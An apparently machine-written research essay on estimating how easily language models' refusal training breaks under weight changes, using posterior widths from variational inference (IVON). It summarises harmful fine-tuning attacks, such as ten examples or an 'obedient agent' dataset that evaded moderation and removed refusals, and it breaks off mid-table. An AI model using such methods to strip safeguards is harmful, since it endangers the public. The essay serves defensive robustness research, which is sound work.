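# Posterior Width from Mean-Field Variational Inference as a Measure of How Easily Safety Fine-Tuning Breaks When Weights Change

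## Safety fine-tuning and the ways weights change afterwards

Safety fine-tuning is the stage of training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. Refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does, so later changes to the weights can weaken or remove refusals, sometimes unintentionally. A developer about to release a model therefore has reason to ask how much change its refusals will survive. The developer can test this directly by attacking copies of the model and counting the attacks that succeed, but this is slow and covers only the attacks that somebody thought of. A measure computed from the unchanged model would be faster to obtain, but its reliability depends on the kind of change whose effects it has to predict.

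*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of open models, describes a model's weights as the numerical parameters that define how it behaves and capture what it has learned. Even a small chat model has about three billion. Together they determine how probable the model makes each possible next word or piece of a word, given the text so far. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. For language models the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the wanted reply, with the sign flipped. This loss is zero when the model was certain to give the wanted reply and grows as that reply becomes less probable. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight, and training moves the weights in small steps against it.

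Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ ; θ + Δθ)

where sᵢ is a standing instruction to the model, uᵢ a user's message and aᵢ the answer the trainer wants. Nothing in the formula depends on what the answers contain. If the messages are harmful requests and the answers are refusals, minimising it is safety fine-tuning. If the answers comply, the same procedure takes the refusals out again.

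In practice, developers combine several methods. *RISA* (2026), a paper on calibrating refusals, describes how the main ones developed. InstructGPT combined fine-tuning on demonstrations with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model using a reward learned from people's rankings of its outputs. Direct Preference Optimization, which came later, trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. A small amount of safety data can improve safety, but too much makes the model refuse harmless prompts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses a typical research set-up, fine-tuning three base models of eight or nine billion weights on 16,000 ordinary prompts from the instruction dataset Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails.

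The safety loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the desired refusals on a set of harmful prompts. During fine-tuning, the developer instead minimises a loss over all the training examples, most of which do not concern refusals.

### Scoring refusals

Safety studies usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that the model answers instead of refusing, rather than the safety loss. The ASR depends on how replies are classified. Keyword matching searches each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every reply without one as a success. It is fast, but it checks only format. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks through prompts, points out that such checks count harmless replies that happen not to refuse and miss harmful ones that open with a warning. A model judge is a second language model that reads the request and grades the reply. Qi and colleagues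 had GPT-4 grade replies from 1 to 5 and reported the share that scored 5 as the "harmfulness rate". For one fine-tuned model, this rate was 31.8%, while keyword matching flagged 44.6% of the same replies.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how much the choice of scoring method matters. It applied eight methods to identical outputs. For 520 replies by Llama-3-8B-Instruct under one attack, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, compared with 5.0% by a human annotator's labels. The cutoff also affected the result. When one judge graded replies from 1 to 5, counting grades of 3 and above as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only the top grade gave 1.3%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that model judges often did little better than chance on 6,642 human-labelled outputs, produced mostly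 under prompt attacks.

A model's rank by ASR seems to depend less on the scorer than the ASR itself does. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), a keyword judge and a model judge gave different ASRs but ranked 79 models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87. ASRs from different studies are therefore not directly comparable. Comparing one model before and after a weight change, with the same scorer, is more reliable, but the weight change can alter the style of the replies and therefore the scorer's error.

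### Four kinds of weight change

A change to the weights is a list of numbers, one per weight, and like an arrow it has a length and a direction. Four kinds of change recur in the literature, and they differ mostly in who controls the direction.

To apply random weight noise, an experimenter adds a random number to each weight, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The experimenter controls the size of the noise but not its direction, which makes it a convenient probe. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used it to map the "safety basin", the region around a model's weights in which noise leaves the model's refusals intact. Deployed models rarely undergo purely random weight changes.

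Quantisation changes a safety-tuned model's weights by rounding them to fewer bits so that the model fits on a laptop or phone. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) describes the common case, in which each weight becomes one of sixteen values and a third party often makes the copy with a single command. That person chooses a format, and the rounding rule and the original weights then determine the direction in which the weights change. However, an attacker who prepares the original weights in advance can make the rounded copy misbehave.

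Kaya tested whether rounding error acts like random noise in three small models, and found that the size of a weight change did not by itself determine its effect on refusals. On 400 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round refusals), 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8%, down from 45.0% at full precision, but it also refused more harmless requests phrased in the same style, so the drop was not purely a gain in safety. Rounding had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-3B. When Kaya forced the first words of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy went on to harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%. Random errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero in both models. However, Kaya used only six random draws per model, and in Llama shuffled versions of the real error still produced about half its effect, so the results do not fully separate the effect of rounding error from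 that of noise.

Benign fine-tuning is when a company or hobbyist adapts a model to an ordinary task without aiming to weaken its refusals. The training data determine the direction in which the weights move, and that direction can reduce safety even when the data look harmless. In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca for one epoch (one pass through the data), and its harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. The rate for Llama-2-7b-Chat rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. (The first pair of figures is sometimes attributed to Llama-2-7B, as in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), but it belongs to GPT-3.5.) Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers selected harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful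 ones, and found that training on them degraded safety.

In harmful fine-tuning, someone who wants to remove the model's refusals chooses the direction in which the weights change. Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for five epochs, which cost less than $0.20. Five gradient steps on the same ten examples raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fine-tuning on fifty examples raised it to 80.3%. Data that doesn't look harmful can also work. Ten examples that only trained GPT-3.5 to play an "absolutely obedient agent" raised its rate to 87.3%, and the moderation tools that the researchers tried flagged none of them.

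An attacker can fine-tune a closed model without having its weights if the provider offers fine-tuning as a service, as OpenAI did here. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it without going through a provider. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

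Newer models are also vulnerable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks, eight of them on the weights, against 21 open models. They scored the results from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the replies complied with harmful requests, and kept only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by at most a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after benign fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious attacks. The benign figure is pessimistic, because the researchers searched 40 training configurations for each attack and reported the most harmful. Even so, the gap is large, which fits the idea that the direction of the weight change matters a great deal.

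### A valley with two weights

A model with only two weights shows why direction can matter so much. Picture the safety loss as the height of the ground and the two weights as map coordinates, and suppose that the ground forms a long valley:

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(100w₁² + w₂²)

The lowest point is at (0, 0). A step of 0.1 along w₁ climbs the steep wall and raises the loss by 0.5. The same step along w₂ follows the valley floor and raises it by 0.005, a hundred times less. At the bottom the gradient is zero, so it gives no warning of the difference. That information is in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the ground curves:

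| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 100 | 0 |
| w₂ | 0 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along the valley's own axes, here 100 and 1. The largest eigenvalue is the worst-direction sharpness. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, also equals the sum of the eigenvalues, 101. Dividing the trace by the number of weights, two, gives the average curvature, 50.5.

The steep and flat directions of a valley need not line up with the weight axes. If we rotate this valley by 45 degrees, the loss climbs steeply when both weights increase together and hardly at all when one rises as the other falls. The diagonal entries of the Hessian are now both 50.5, and the off-diagonal entries have gone from zero to 49.5, but the eigenvalues are still 100 and 1. Looking at one weight at a time shows moderate curvature for each and misses both the steep direction and the flat one.

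Random noise with standard deviation σ in each weight raises the loss on average by ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. An adversary can put a change of the same typical length entirely in the direction of highest curvature. In the two-weight valley, this raises the loss only about twice as much as the noise does. With a million weights, where one direction has curvature 100 and all the others have curvature 1, the average curvature is barely above 1 and the adversary raises the loss about a hundred times as much as the noise. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with seven or eight billion weights. Moving the weights in most random directions did not affect performance up to a certain distance, while the worst direction they could find destroyed it at the smallest step they plotted.

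For a model of three billion weights the Hessian has nine billion billion entries, so nobody writes it out. A common substitute is the Fisher information. Take replies that the model itself generates, compute the gradient of the log-probability of each, multiply each gradient by itself to form a matrix, and average:

F = E[∇log p · (∇log p)ᵀ]

Each diagonal entry of F is the average squared slope for one weight, and the diagonal is far easier to estimate than the whole matrix. When the model's probabilities fit the data well, F is close to the Hessian of the negative log-likelihood.

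The valley picture also assumes that the model sits at the bottom. For a small change δ, the loss changes by roughly g·δ + ½δᵀHδ, where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. The first term vanishes for every δ only if g is zero. Training on a mixture of ordinary and safety examples doesn't ensure this for the safety loss, and Kaya's measurements suggest that it may not be true. If g were zero, a rounding error and its mirror image would do about equal harm. In Kaya's two models, their estimated effects had opposite signs and grew almost in proportion to the size of the error, as expected when the gradient term dominates. Kaya measured compliance rates rather than the safety loss, so this is only an analogy, but it is a reason not to rely on curvature alone.

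A measure computed before any tampering might predict how much the weights can change before a model stops refusing harmful requests. One candidate is the width of a mean-field posterior, a Gaussian distribution over the weights that gives each weight its own mean and variance and ignores correlations between them. Another is the sharpness penalised by SAM, a training method that favours weights around which the loss changes little. There is no settled method yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists it as unclear how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

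Posterior width could not certify that a model's refusals will hold against every attacker. Casper and colleagues write that enough data and fine-tuning will remove any model's safeguards, and that a developer can only hope to make the work onerous. There is also little variation to predict in how harmful models become after a determined attack. The models of seven and eight billion weights that Hossain and colleagues tested without added defences all had average harmfulness scores between 0.82 and 0.85 after malicious attacks. Models might still differ in tamper resistance, the amount of data, computation and effort needed to make them that harmful.

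## What the variance of a mean-field posterior measures

Ordinary training produces one value for each weight. Bayesian training instead produces a probability distribution over the weights, called the posterior. A setting of the weights is probable under the posterior if it fits the training data well and was plausible under the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing the data, which is usually a Gaussian centred on zero. The posterior is wide when many settings around the trained one fit the data almost equally well, so its width seems like a natural measure of how far the weights can move before the model's behaviour suffers.

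If ℓ(θ) is the average negative log-likelihood on N training examples, the exact posterior is proportional to exp(−Nℓ(θ)) times the prior. For a large network, this distribution cannot be computed or stored. Variational inference approximates it with the closest match from a simpler family of distributions. In the mean-field family, weight i has only a mean mᵢ and a variance σᵢ², so the approximation for a model with three billion weights requires six billion numbers.

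### The objective and the variance formula

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, write the quantity to minimise as

λ · E_q[ℓ(θ)] + KL(q ‖ p)

where q is the mean-field posterior and p the prior. E_q[ℓ(θ)] is the average loss over weights drawn at random from q. (SAM looks at the worst case nearby instead of the average.) KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals the prior and grows as the two move apart. The number λ sets the balance between them. Setting λ = N gives standard variational inference, and a larger λ gives a narrower posterior.

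*Rethinking Sharpness-Aware Minimization as Variational Inference* (Ujváry, Telek and colleagues, 2022) credits this objective to a 1993 paper by Hinton and van Camp. Graves (2011) and Blundell and colleagues (2015) minimised it by ordinary gradient descent on the means and standard deviations. Their results were promising, but according to Shen and colleagues the methods did not scale to larger networks.

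To find the best variance for weight i, differentiate both terms with respect to σᵢ². A little extra variance in one weight raises the average loss at a rate of ½E_q[Hᵢᵢ], where Hᵢᵢ is that weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian. This is the same rule that gave the cost of random noise in the two-weight valley. If the prior has variance 1/s₀ (so s₀ is its precision), the part of the KL term that depends on σᵢ² is ½(s₀σᵢ² − log σᵢ²), and its derivative is ½(s₀ − 1/σᵢ²). At the minimum the derivatives cancel:

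½λ·E_q[Hᵢᵢ] + ½s₀ − 1/(2σᵢ²) = 0

σᵢ² = 1 / (λ·E_q[Hᵢᵢ] + s₀)

Widening the posterior lowers the KL term through its logarithm, but it also adds noise to the weight, which raises the expected loss faster where the loss is sharply curved. At the best variance, a little more width would raise the expected loss by as much as it lowers the KL term, so a wide posterior for a weight means that the loss has low curvature in that weight.

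If λ = 1 and the prior is negligible, the posterior variances in the valley with curvatures 100 and 1 are 0.01 and 1, so the widths are 0.1 and 1. Moving either weight by one width raises the loss by 0.5. In general, when the prior is negligible, a weight's posterior width is the standard deviation of the noise that, added to that weight alone, raises λ times the loss by one half on average.

A width therefore means little unless we know λ and s₀. Doubling λ halves every variance that the data determine. If a weight's curvature is much smaller than s₀/λ, its variance is that of the prior, and reducing the curvature further would not change it.

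The formula also contains no gradient. Fitting the means and variances together brings the means to a point where the average gradient balances the pull of the prior. The safety loss may still have a gradient there, as Kaya's rounding experiments suggested, but its steepness would not affect the width.

### How IVON fits the posterior

Shen and colleagues minimise the objective with an optimiser, IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). For every weight, IVON stores a mean m and a running estimate h of the curvature, and computes the width from h. One training step runs as follows.

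1. Draw a set of weights from the current posterior: θ = m + σε, where ε is a fresh standard Gaussian number for each weight.
2. Compute the gradient ĝ of the loss at θ on a batch of examples.
3. Estimate the curvature of each weight as ĥ = ĝ(θ − m)/σ².
4. Update the running averages. For the gradient this is ordinary momentum. For the curvature, the new h is β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ plus a small correction that keeps h positive.
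5. Update the mean: m ← m − α(g + δm)/(h + δ), where g is the averaged gradient, α the learning rate and δ the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.
6. Update the width: σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)).

The estimate in step 3 works because a curved loss has a different slope on each side of the mean. If the loss is quadratic, the gradient for weight i at θ is its gradient at m plus Hᵢᵢ(θᵢ − mᵢ), plus terms from the other weights. When this sum is multiplied by (θᵢ − mᵢ)/σᵢ² and averaged over many draws, the term from the gradient at m averages to zero because the noise is as often positive as negative. The terms from the other weights also average to zero because IVON draws each weight independently, leaving Hᵢᵢ. Step 6 is the variance formula with λδ in place of s₀.

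Apart from the random draw, IVON closely resembles Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) compares the two. Where IVON estimates curvature, Adam uses the squared gradient, which is large wherever the loss is steep, whether or not it is curved. When Shen and colleagues used the squared batch gradient in IVON, the accuracy of a small image classifier fell from 92.6% to 88.8%, and its calibration error (the gap between its confidence and its accuracy) rose from 0.009 to 0.070.

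The largest model they trained from scratch had the GPT-2 architecture and 773 million weights. After about 50 billion tokens of web text, IVON reached a perplexity of 12.6, against 13.0 for AdamW, a common variant of Adam. (Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text.) IVON also improved perplexity by 0.4 for a model with 355 million weights and by 0.2 for one with 125 million. They describe IVON's time and memory needs as nearly identical to AdamW's. That was true for a small image classifier, but the smallest GPT-2 model took 18.5 hours to train with IVON and 15.0 with AdamW. The middle one took 44.7 hours against 37.5 and needed 17% more memory. They suggest that unoptimised code was part of the reason. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) later reported that IVON added between 0.8% and 4.2% to training time, rising with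 model size.

For models with billions of weights, the evidence comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and, for each chosen weight matrix, trains two narrow matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it. In *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on six sets of common-sense questions. Compared with AdamW, using IVON's posterior means as the weights raised average accuracy from 76.1% to 78.9% and reduced calibration error from 21.8 to 17.2 points. Averaging the predictions of ten draws from the posterior reduced calibration error further, to 10.6 points, but lowered accuracy by about a point. IVON lengthened each training step by less than 1%.

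A follow-up by the same group, *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025), tested the widths more directly. On Llama-3.2-3B, the group set a fraction of the adapter's weights to zero after training. Removing the widest weights first preserved more accuracy than removing weights at random, as expected if wide weights matter less. With the widest tenth removed, average accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 79.5% for AdamW. On mathematics problems with Qwen-2.5-3B, removing the widest weights was essential to the gains from sampling, and the group suggests that random draws of these weights can damage the model. If so, some of the largest widths were larger than the noise the model could tolerate.

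None of these experiments measured refusals. The LoRA widths describe only A and B, not the billions of frozen weights, which an attacker who has the model can also change.

### How far to trust the fitted widths

A single draw gives a very noisy estimate of curvature, so β₂ has to be close to 1. Shen and colleagues found that 0.99999 worked well. With that value, the running average changes so slowly that, ignoring the small correction in step 4, the starting value h₀ still has 99% of the weight after 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, the length of the GPT-2 runs in *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025), its share would be about 37%. After a short fine-tuning run, the reported widths could therefore depend more on the researcher's choice of h₀ than on the loss.

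Task performance is a weak check on that choice. Shen and colleagues trained one image classifier with twelve values of h₀. At 0.001, its accuracy was 9.9%, no better than chance. Between 0.1 and 5, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point, although the starting widths differed by a factor of up to about seven. Calibration error varied more, from 0.007 to 0.039.

Practical advice about the settings is mostly about stable training. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) recommends combining a small h₀ with a large λ to keep training stable. Cong and colleagues (2024) advise starting the variances near their final size, which requires knowing roughly what that size will be. Such choices can be sensible for training but still make the widths hard to interpret.

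Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026) describe the worst reported failure in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*. They used IVON to fit a network of only 83 weights to 200 noisy points on a curve. They tried 160 combinations of settings, and only 26 gave a reasonable fit after 500 passes through the data. Even with the best combination, training diverged on 14 of 20 newly drawn datasets.

A failure rate of 14 in 20 may not be typical of IVON. Herbrich and colleagues were introducing a rival method, and the combination they chose set β₂ to 0.9999, the highest value in their search. Shen and colleagues had warned that training can become unstable at that value. Herbrich and colleagues also describe IVON as averaging squared gradients, as Adam does. If their code did so too, they tested a different algorithm. Still, their search shows that even a small network and a simple problem do not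 guarantee a usable posterior.

Fitting a posterior during training also changes the model whose width it is supposed to measure. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Cong and colleagues, 2025) found that variational training settles in flatter regions than gradient descent, and that the flatness depends on the posterior's covariance and the number of random draws per step. *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* (2026) reports that fewer draws lead to flatter regions, although its theory leaves out momentum and random batches, which practical training uses. IVON's widths therefore describe the model that IVON trained. To measure the widths of an existing model, a developer has to fix the means at that model's weights and estimate only the variances.

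### Two weights that move together

Better estimation cannot remove every error. The mean-field family ignores correlations, so even the best member of it can misrepresent a loss in which the effect of one weight depends on another. Take a quadratic loss with its minimum at zero and this Hessian:

| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| w₂ | 9.9 | 10.1 |

The Hessian's eigenvalues are 20, in the direction where both weights rise together, and 0.2, in the direction where one rises as the other falls. With λ = 1 and a negligible prior, the exact posterior is a Gaussian whose covariance matrix is the inverse of the Hessian, with 2.525 in both diagonal entries and −2.475 in the other two. The mean-field variance is 1/10.1, or 0.099, for each weight.

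| | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Mean-field ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either weight, whatever the other does | 2.525 | 0.099 | 0.04 |
| Both weights rising together | 0.05 | 0.099 | 1.98 |
| One rising as the other falls | 5 | 0.099 | 0.02 |

If w₂ stays at zero, w₁ can move by about 0.3 before the loss rises by one half. If w₂ can compensate by moving the opposite way, w₁ can move about five times as far. The mean-field width is the smaller of these distances, because it measures how far one weight can move while all the others stay fixed.

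Statisticians have long known that mean-field posteriors tend to be too narrow. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) analyses how a Gaussian without correlations underestimates both the variance of individual variables and the overall spread. When width is used as a safety measure, underestimating it leads to caution. But in the direction where both weights rise together, which is where the loss rises fastest, the mean-field variance is twice the exact one, so the measure would understate the risk.

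A different rule for choosing the closest Gaussian would not solve the problem. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that when the exact posterior has correlations, an approximation without them can match at most one of three things: the variance of each weight, the precision of each weight (one over its variance with the others held fixed, if the posterior is Gaussian), or the overall volume of the distribution. The standard choice, minimising KL(q ‖ posterior), gets the precisions right, while minimising KL(posterior ‖ q) gets the variances right. In the two-weight example, the second choice would give each weight a variance of 2.525, about fifty times the exact variance in the steep direction. The standard choice is therefore better for judging how much change a model can take.

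Replacing both 9.9s with zeros leaves the mean-field variances at 0.099 but changes both eigenvalues to 10.1. The worst direction is now about half as steep as before.

### From two weights to billions

The ambiguity grows with the number of weights. Suppose a model has P weights, every diagonal entry of its Hessian is h, and the loss doesn't curve downward in any direction. The eigenvalues then add up to P·h. The largest eigenvalue can be anywhere from h, if they are all equal, to P·h, if one direction has all the curvature. The posterior widths are the same in both cases. So for a model with three billion weights, the widths alone leave the sharpness in the worst direction uncertain by a factor of three billion.

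The earlier example of a million weights, with curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in all the others, shows how this can hide a weakness. If the steep direction lies along a single weight, that weight has a width of 0.1 while the rest have a width of 1, so it is easy to find. If the steep direction runs equally through all the weights, each diagonal entry is 1.0001 and every width is almost exactly 1, as if the steep direction didn't exist. The mean-field variance in that direction is then a hundred times too large.

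*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves two general results about this pattern in Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior is available for comparison. Along the direction in which the exact posterior is narrowest, the mean-field variance is at least as large as the exact variance. The ratio of mean-field to exact variance, averaged over the principal directions of the exact posterior, always equals 1. In the two-weight example, the ratios are 1.98 and 0.02. With many weights, a large number of flat directions can have ratios near zero, in which case a few steep ones must have very large ratios to keep the average at 1.

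In linear regression with the same prior variance for every weight, the exact posterior is narrowest in the direction in which the training inputs vary most, so mean-field predictions are on average at least as uncertain as exact ones for test inputs that resemble the training data. Odgers and colleagues studied an extreme case in which all the inputs lay on one line at an angle to every axis. The mean-field predictions were close to the exact ones with two weights, but with 1,024 weights they were almost indistinguishable from the prior's, although the exact posterior had narrowed considerably. The data's information was spread over so many diagonal entries that the prior outweighed it in each one.

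Multiplying all the variances by a single factor does not fix this. In the two-weight example, halving them makes the variance about right along the steep direction but even more of an underestimate along the flat one. Odgers and colleagues saw the same conflict with real regression data. Smaller variances brought the predictions closest to the exact ones for inputs like the training data, but unfamiliar inputs always needed larger variances than familiar ones.

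Linear regression is far simpler than a language model, and their evidence on neural networks is preliminary. They trained two small networks with IVON on the same data, one with 16 units per layer and the other with 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger network's predictions were much less certain, as the theory would suggest. They point out that earlier studies of deep networks found a few steep directions among many flat ones, the arrangement in which the mean-field error is largest. If the result holds for language models, a larger model could have a wider posterior without being more robust.

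Symmetries in a network's weights add a source of error that linear regression lacks. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the network's outputs, so the exact posterior has many separate peaks of equal height. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that such symmetries worsen the mean-field fit and help explain why it underfits in large models. For local weight changes, the distant copies of a network created by swapping units matter less than continuous symmetries, such as doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it. These rescalings leave the outputs of many networks unchanged but alter the curvature along individual weights, and therefore their posterior widths.

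The clearest comparison in language models comes from the Laplace approximation, which leaves the trained weights unchanged and derives a Gaussian from the curvature around them. In 2025, Cong and colleagues applied it to LoRA adapters they had trained with AdamW on Llama-3.2-3B. A version that kept some of the correlations between weights lowered average accuracy from 79.5% to 79.2%, while a diagonal version, which ignores correlations, lowered it to 76.4%, with a drop of more than ten points on one set of science questions. IVON's posterior also ignores correlations but did not cause such a drop, perhaps because IVON had trained the means under noise from that posterior. Estimating widths for a finished model is closer to the Laplace case, because the weights were not trained to withstand the noise.

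## Building a safety width and comparing it between models

Most of a chat model's training data has nothing to do with refusals. If a developer fits a posterior to all of it, the widths reflect the average curvature over every example, and refusals may contribute very little to that average. Suppose the loss on ordinary examples has curvature 100 in one weight and 1 in another, while the safety loss has curvature 0 in the first and 50 in the second. If one example in a hundred is a refusal, the combined curvatures are 99 and 1.49. The second weight's posterior is then about eight times as wide as the first's, although refusals depend only on the second weight. With one refusal in five, the proportion in the *Beyond Shallow Alignment* mixture, the combined curvatures are 80 and 10.8, so the second weight still has the wider posterior when a measure of safety should give it the narrower one.

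The safety width avoids this problem by using the safety loss alone. The developer keeps the posterior mean at the released weights and fits only the variances. If the mean could move, the fit would drift towards a model that refuses as much as possible, and the widths would describe that model instead of the released one.

### A procedure

There is no standard way to compute a safety width, but existing methods supply the parts.

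1. **Choose the prompts.** They should cover the kinds of request that the model ought to refuse. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, estimated a Fisher matrix for safety from 100 safe replies in BeaverTails. If a weight's gradients are roughly Gaussian, 100 replies determine its diagonal Fisher entry to within about 14% and its width to within about 7%. Real gradients often have heavier tails, so it is worth computing the widths on two halves of the prompts and checking that they agree.
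2. **Choose the refusals.** The developer can write them or sample them from the model. Written refusals in a style that the model rarely uses produce large gradients that have more to do with style than with safety. Sampled replies match the definition of the Fisher matrix, but a few of them may comply with the request. Discarding those leaves an average gradient that is not zero, although it is small if the model almost always refuses.
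3. **Estimate the curvature of each weight.** One option is IVON's estimate. Because the mean never moves, the developer can take a plain average over many draws, repeating until the widths settle, and the starting value h₀ no longer matters. The other option is the diagonal of the Fisher matrix at the released weights. This is never negative, whereas IVON's estimate can be if the safety loss curves downwards. However, it needs a separate gradient for every reply. Shen and colleagues describe this as awkward to implement and report that it doubled the cost of an earlier method.
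4. **Convert curvature into width.** With Fᵢᵢ as the curvature, the variance formula gives σᵢ = 1/√(λFᵢᵢ + s₀).
5. **Summarise the widths** over each layer or the whole model.
6. **Compute a capability width as a control.** The developer repeats the steps with ordinary prompts and good answers, keeping the number of prompts, the typical length of the replies, λ and s₀ the same. A model with narrow safety widths and equally narrow capability widths is fragile in general. If only the safety widths are narrow, noise could remove its refusals while leaving it useful.

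Refusals and capabilities can depend on different weights. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a specific 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing similar proportions of its other weights left its capabilities intact.

### From widths to a predicted rise in loss

A safety width is useful only if it predicts something. For random weight noise, the prediction follows from the approximation used for the two-weight valley. A small change δ alters the safety loss by about g·δ + ½δᵀFδ, with the Fisher matrix F in place of the Hessian. If the noise has mean zero and covariance Σ, the gradient term averages to zero. The other term can be rewritten using δᵀFδ = Tr(F·δδᵀ), where Tr is the trace, and the average of δδᵀ is Σ. Therefore

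E[ΔL] ≈ ½·Tr(F·Σ)

The result holds even if the model is not at the minimum of the safety loss, because the gradient term averages to zero for any noise with mean zero. It does require the noise to be small and F to be close to the Hessian. Springer and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the model is already optimal for safety. For a step of length η in a random direction among n weights, their expected loss is η²·Tr(F)/(2n), which is the same formula with Σ = (η²/n)I.

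When the noise is independent across weights, Σ is diagonal and the off-diagonal entries of F have no effect, so a mean-field posterior loses nothing by ignoring correlations. Safety width is best justified in this case, which includes the Gaussian noise that experimenters usually add.

Comparing two models requires adding the same noise to both. If each model's noise were drawn from its own safety posterior, a fragile model would receive proportionately less noise. With a negligible prior, each weight would then add ½·Fᵢᵢ·σᵢ² = 1/(2λ) to the expected loss, whatever its curvature, so every model with the same number of weights would get the same predicted rise.

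The choice of summary also matters. Suppose models A and B each have 1,000 weights, in ten layers of 100, with λ = 1 and a negligible prior. In model A, every weight has curvature 1. In model B, 999 weights have curvature 0.5 and one has curvature 500.5, so the total curvature is 1,000 in both models.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical width, from the mean of log σ | 1 | 1.41 |
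| Width of the narrowest layer, from its average 1/σ² | 1 | 0.43 |
| Sum of 1/σ² | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected rise in loss from noise of 0.1 per weight | 5 | 5 |

The mean of log σ makes model B look more robust because 999 slightly flatter weights count for more than a single steep one. This mean measures the overall volume of the posterior, which has little to do with the damage that noise causes. The sum of 1/σ² gives the correct prediction. In general, this sum equals λ·Tr(F) plus s₀ for each weight, so subtracting the prior's part and dividing by λ leaves the trace that the formula needs. Springer and colleagues compressed the gradients of each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves a trace but not the entries for individual weights. A similar projection could therefore give the sum for a large model, but not the individual widths.

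The narrowest layer can show where a model is weak only if the summary within each layer is sensitive to steep weights. If the developer had used the mean of log σ within layers, the layer with the steep weight would have had a width of 1.37, compared with 1.41 for the others, and would hardly have stood out. A minimum over many layers is also more sensitive to estimation error than a sum. VISAGE, the safety-basin score of Peng and colleagues, scales noise to each layer's weights. When noise varies by layer in this way, the correct summary is a weighted sum, with each layer's curvature multiplied by the variance of its noise.

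### Why confident refusals look wide

The safety loss can rise without the model ceasing to refuse. If a single token decides whether the model refuses, and p is the probability of the refusing option, then the logit margin z = log(p/(1 − p)) measures how strongly the model favours refusing over complying. The margin is zero when the two are equally likely. If moving a weight by one unit changes z by s, the weight can move by z/s before the model is as likely to comply as to refuse.

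The loss for this token is −log p. Its second derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p), so the weight's Fisher entry is s²·p(1 − p). Suppose further training raises p while s stays the same.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.999 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.000999 | falls 90-fold |
| Posterior width, with a negligible prior | 3.3/(s√λ) | 31.6/(s√λ) | grows 9.5-fold |
| Logit margin | 2.20 | 6.91 | grows 3.1-fold |

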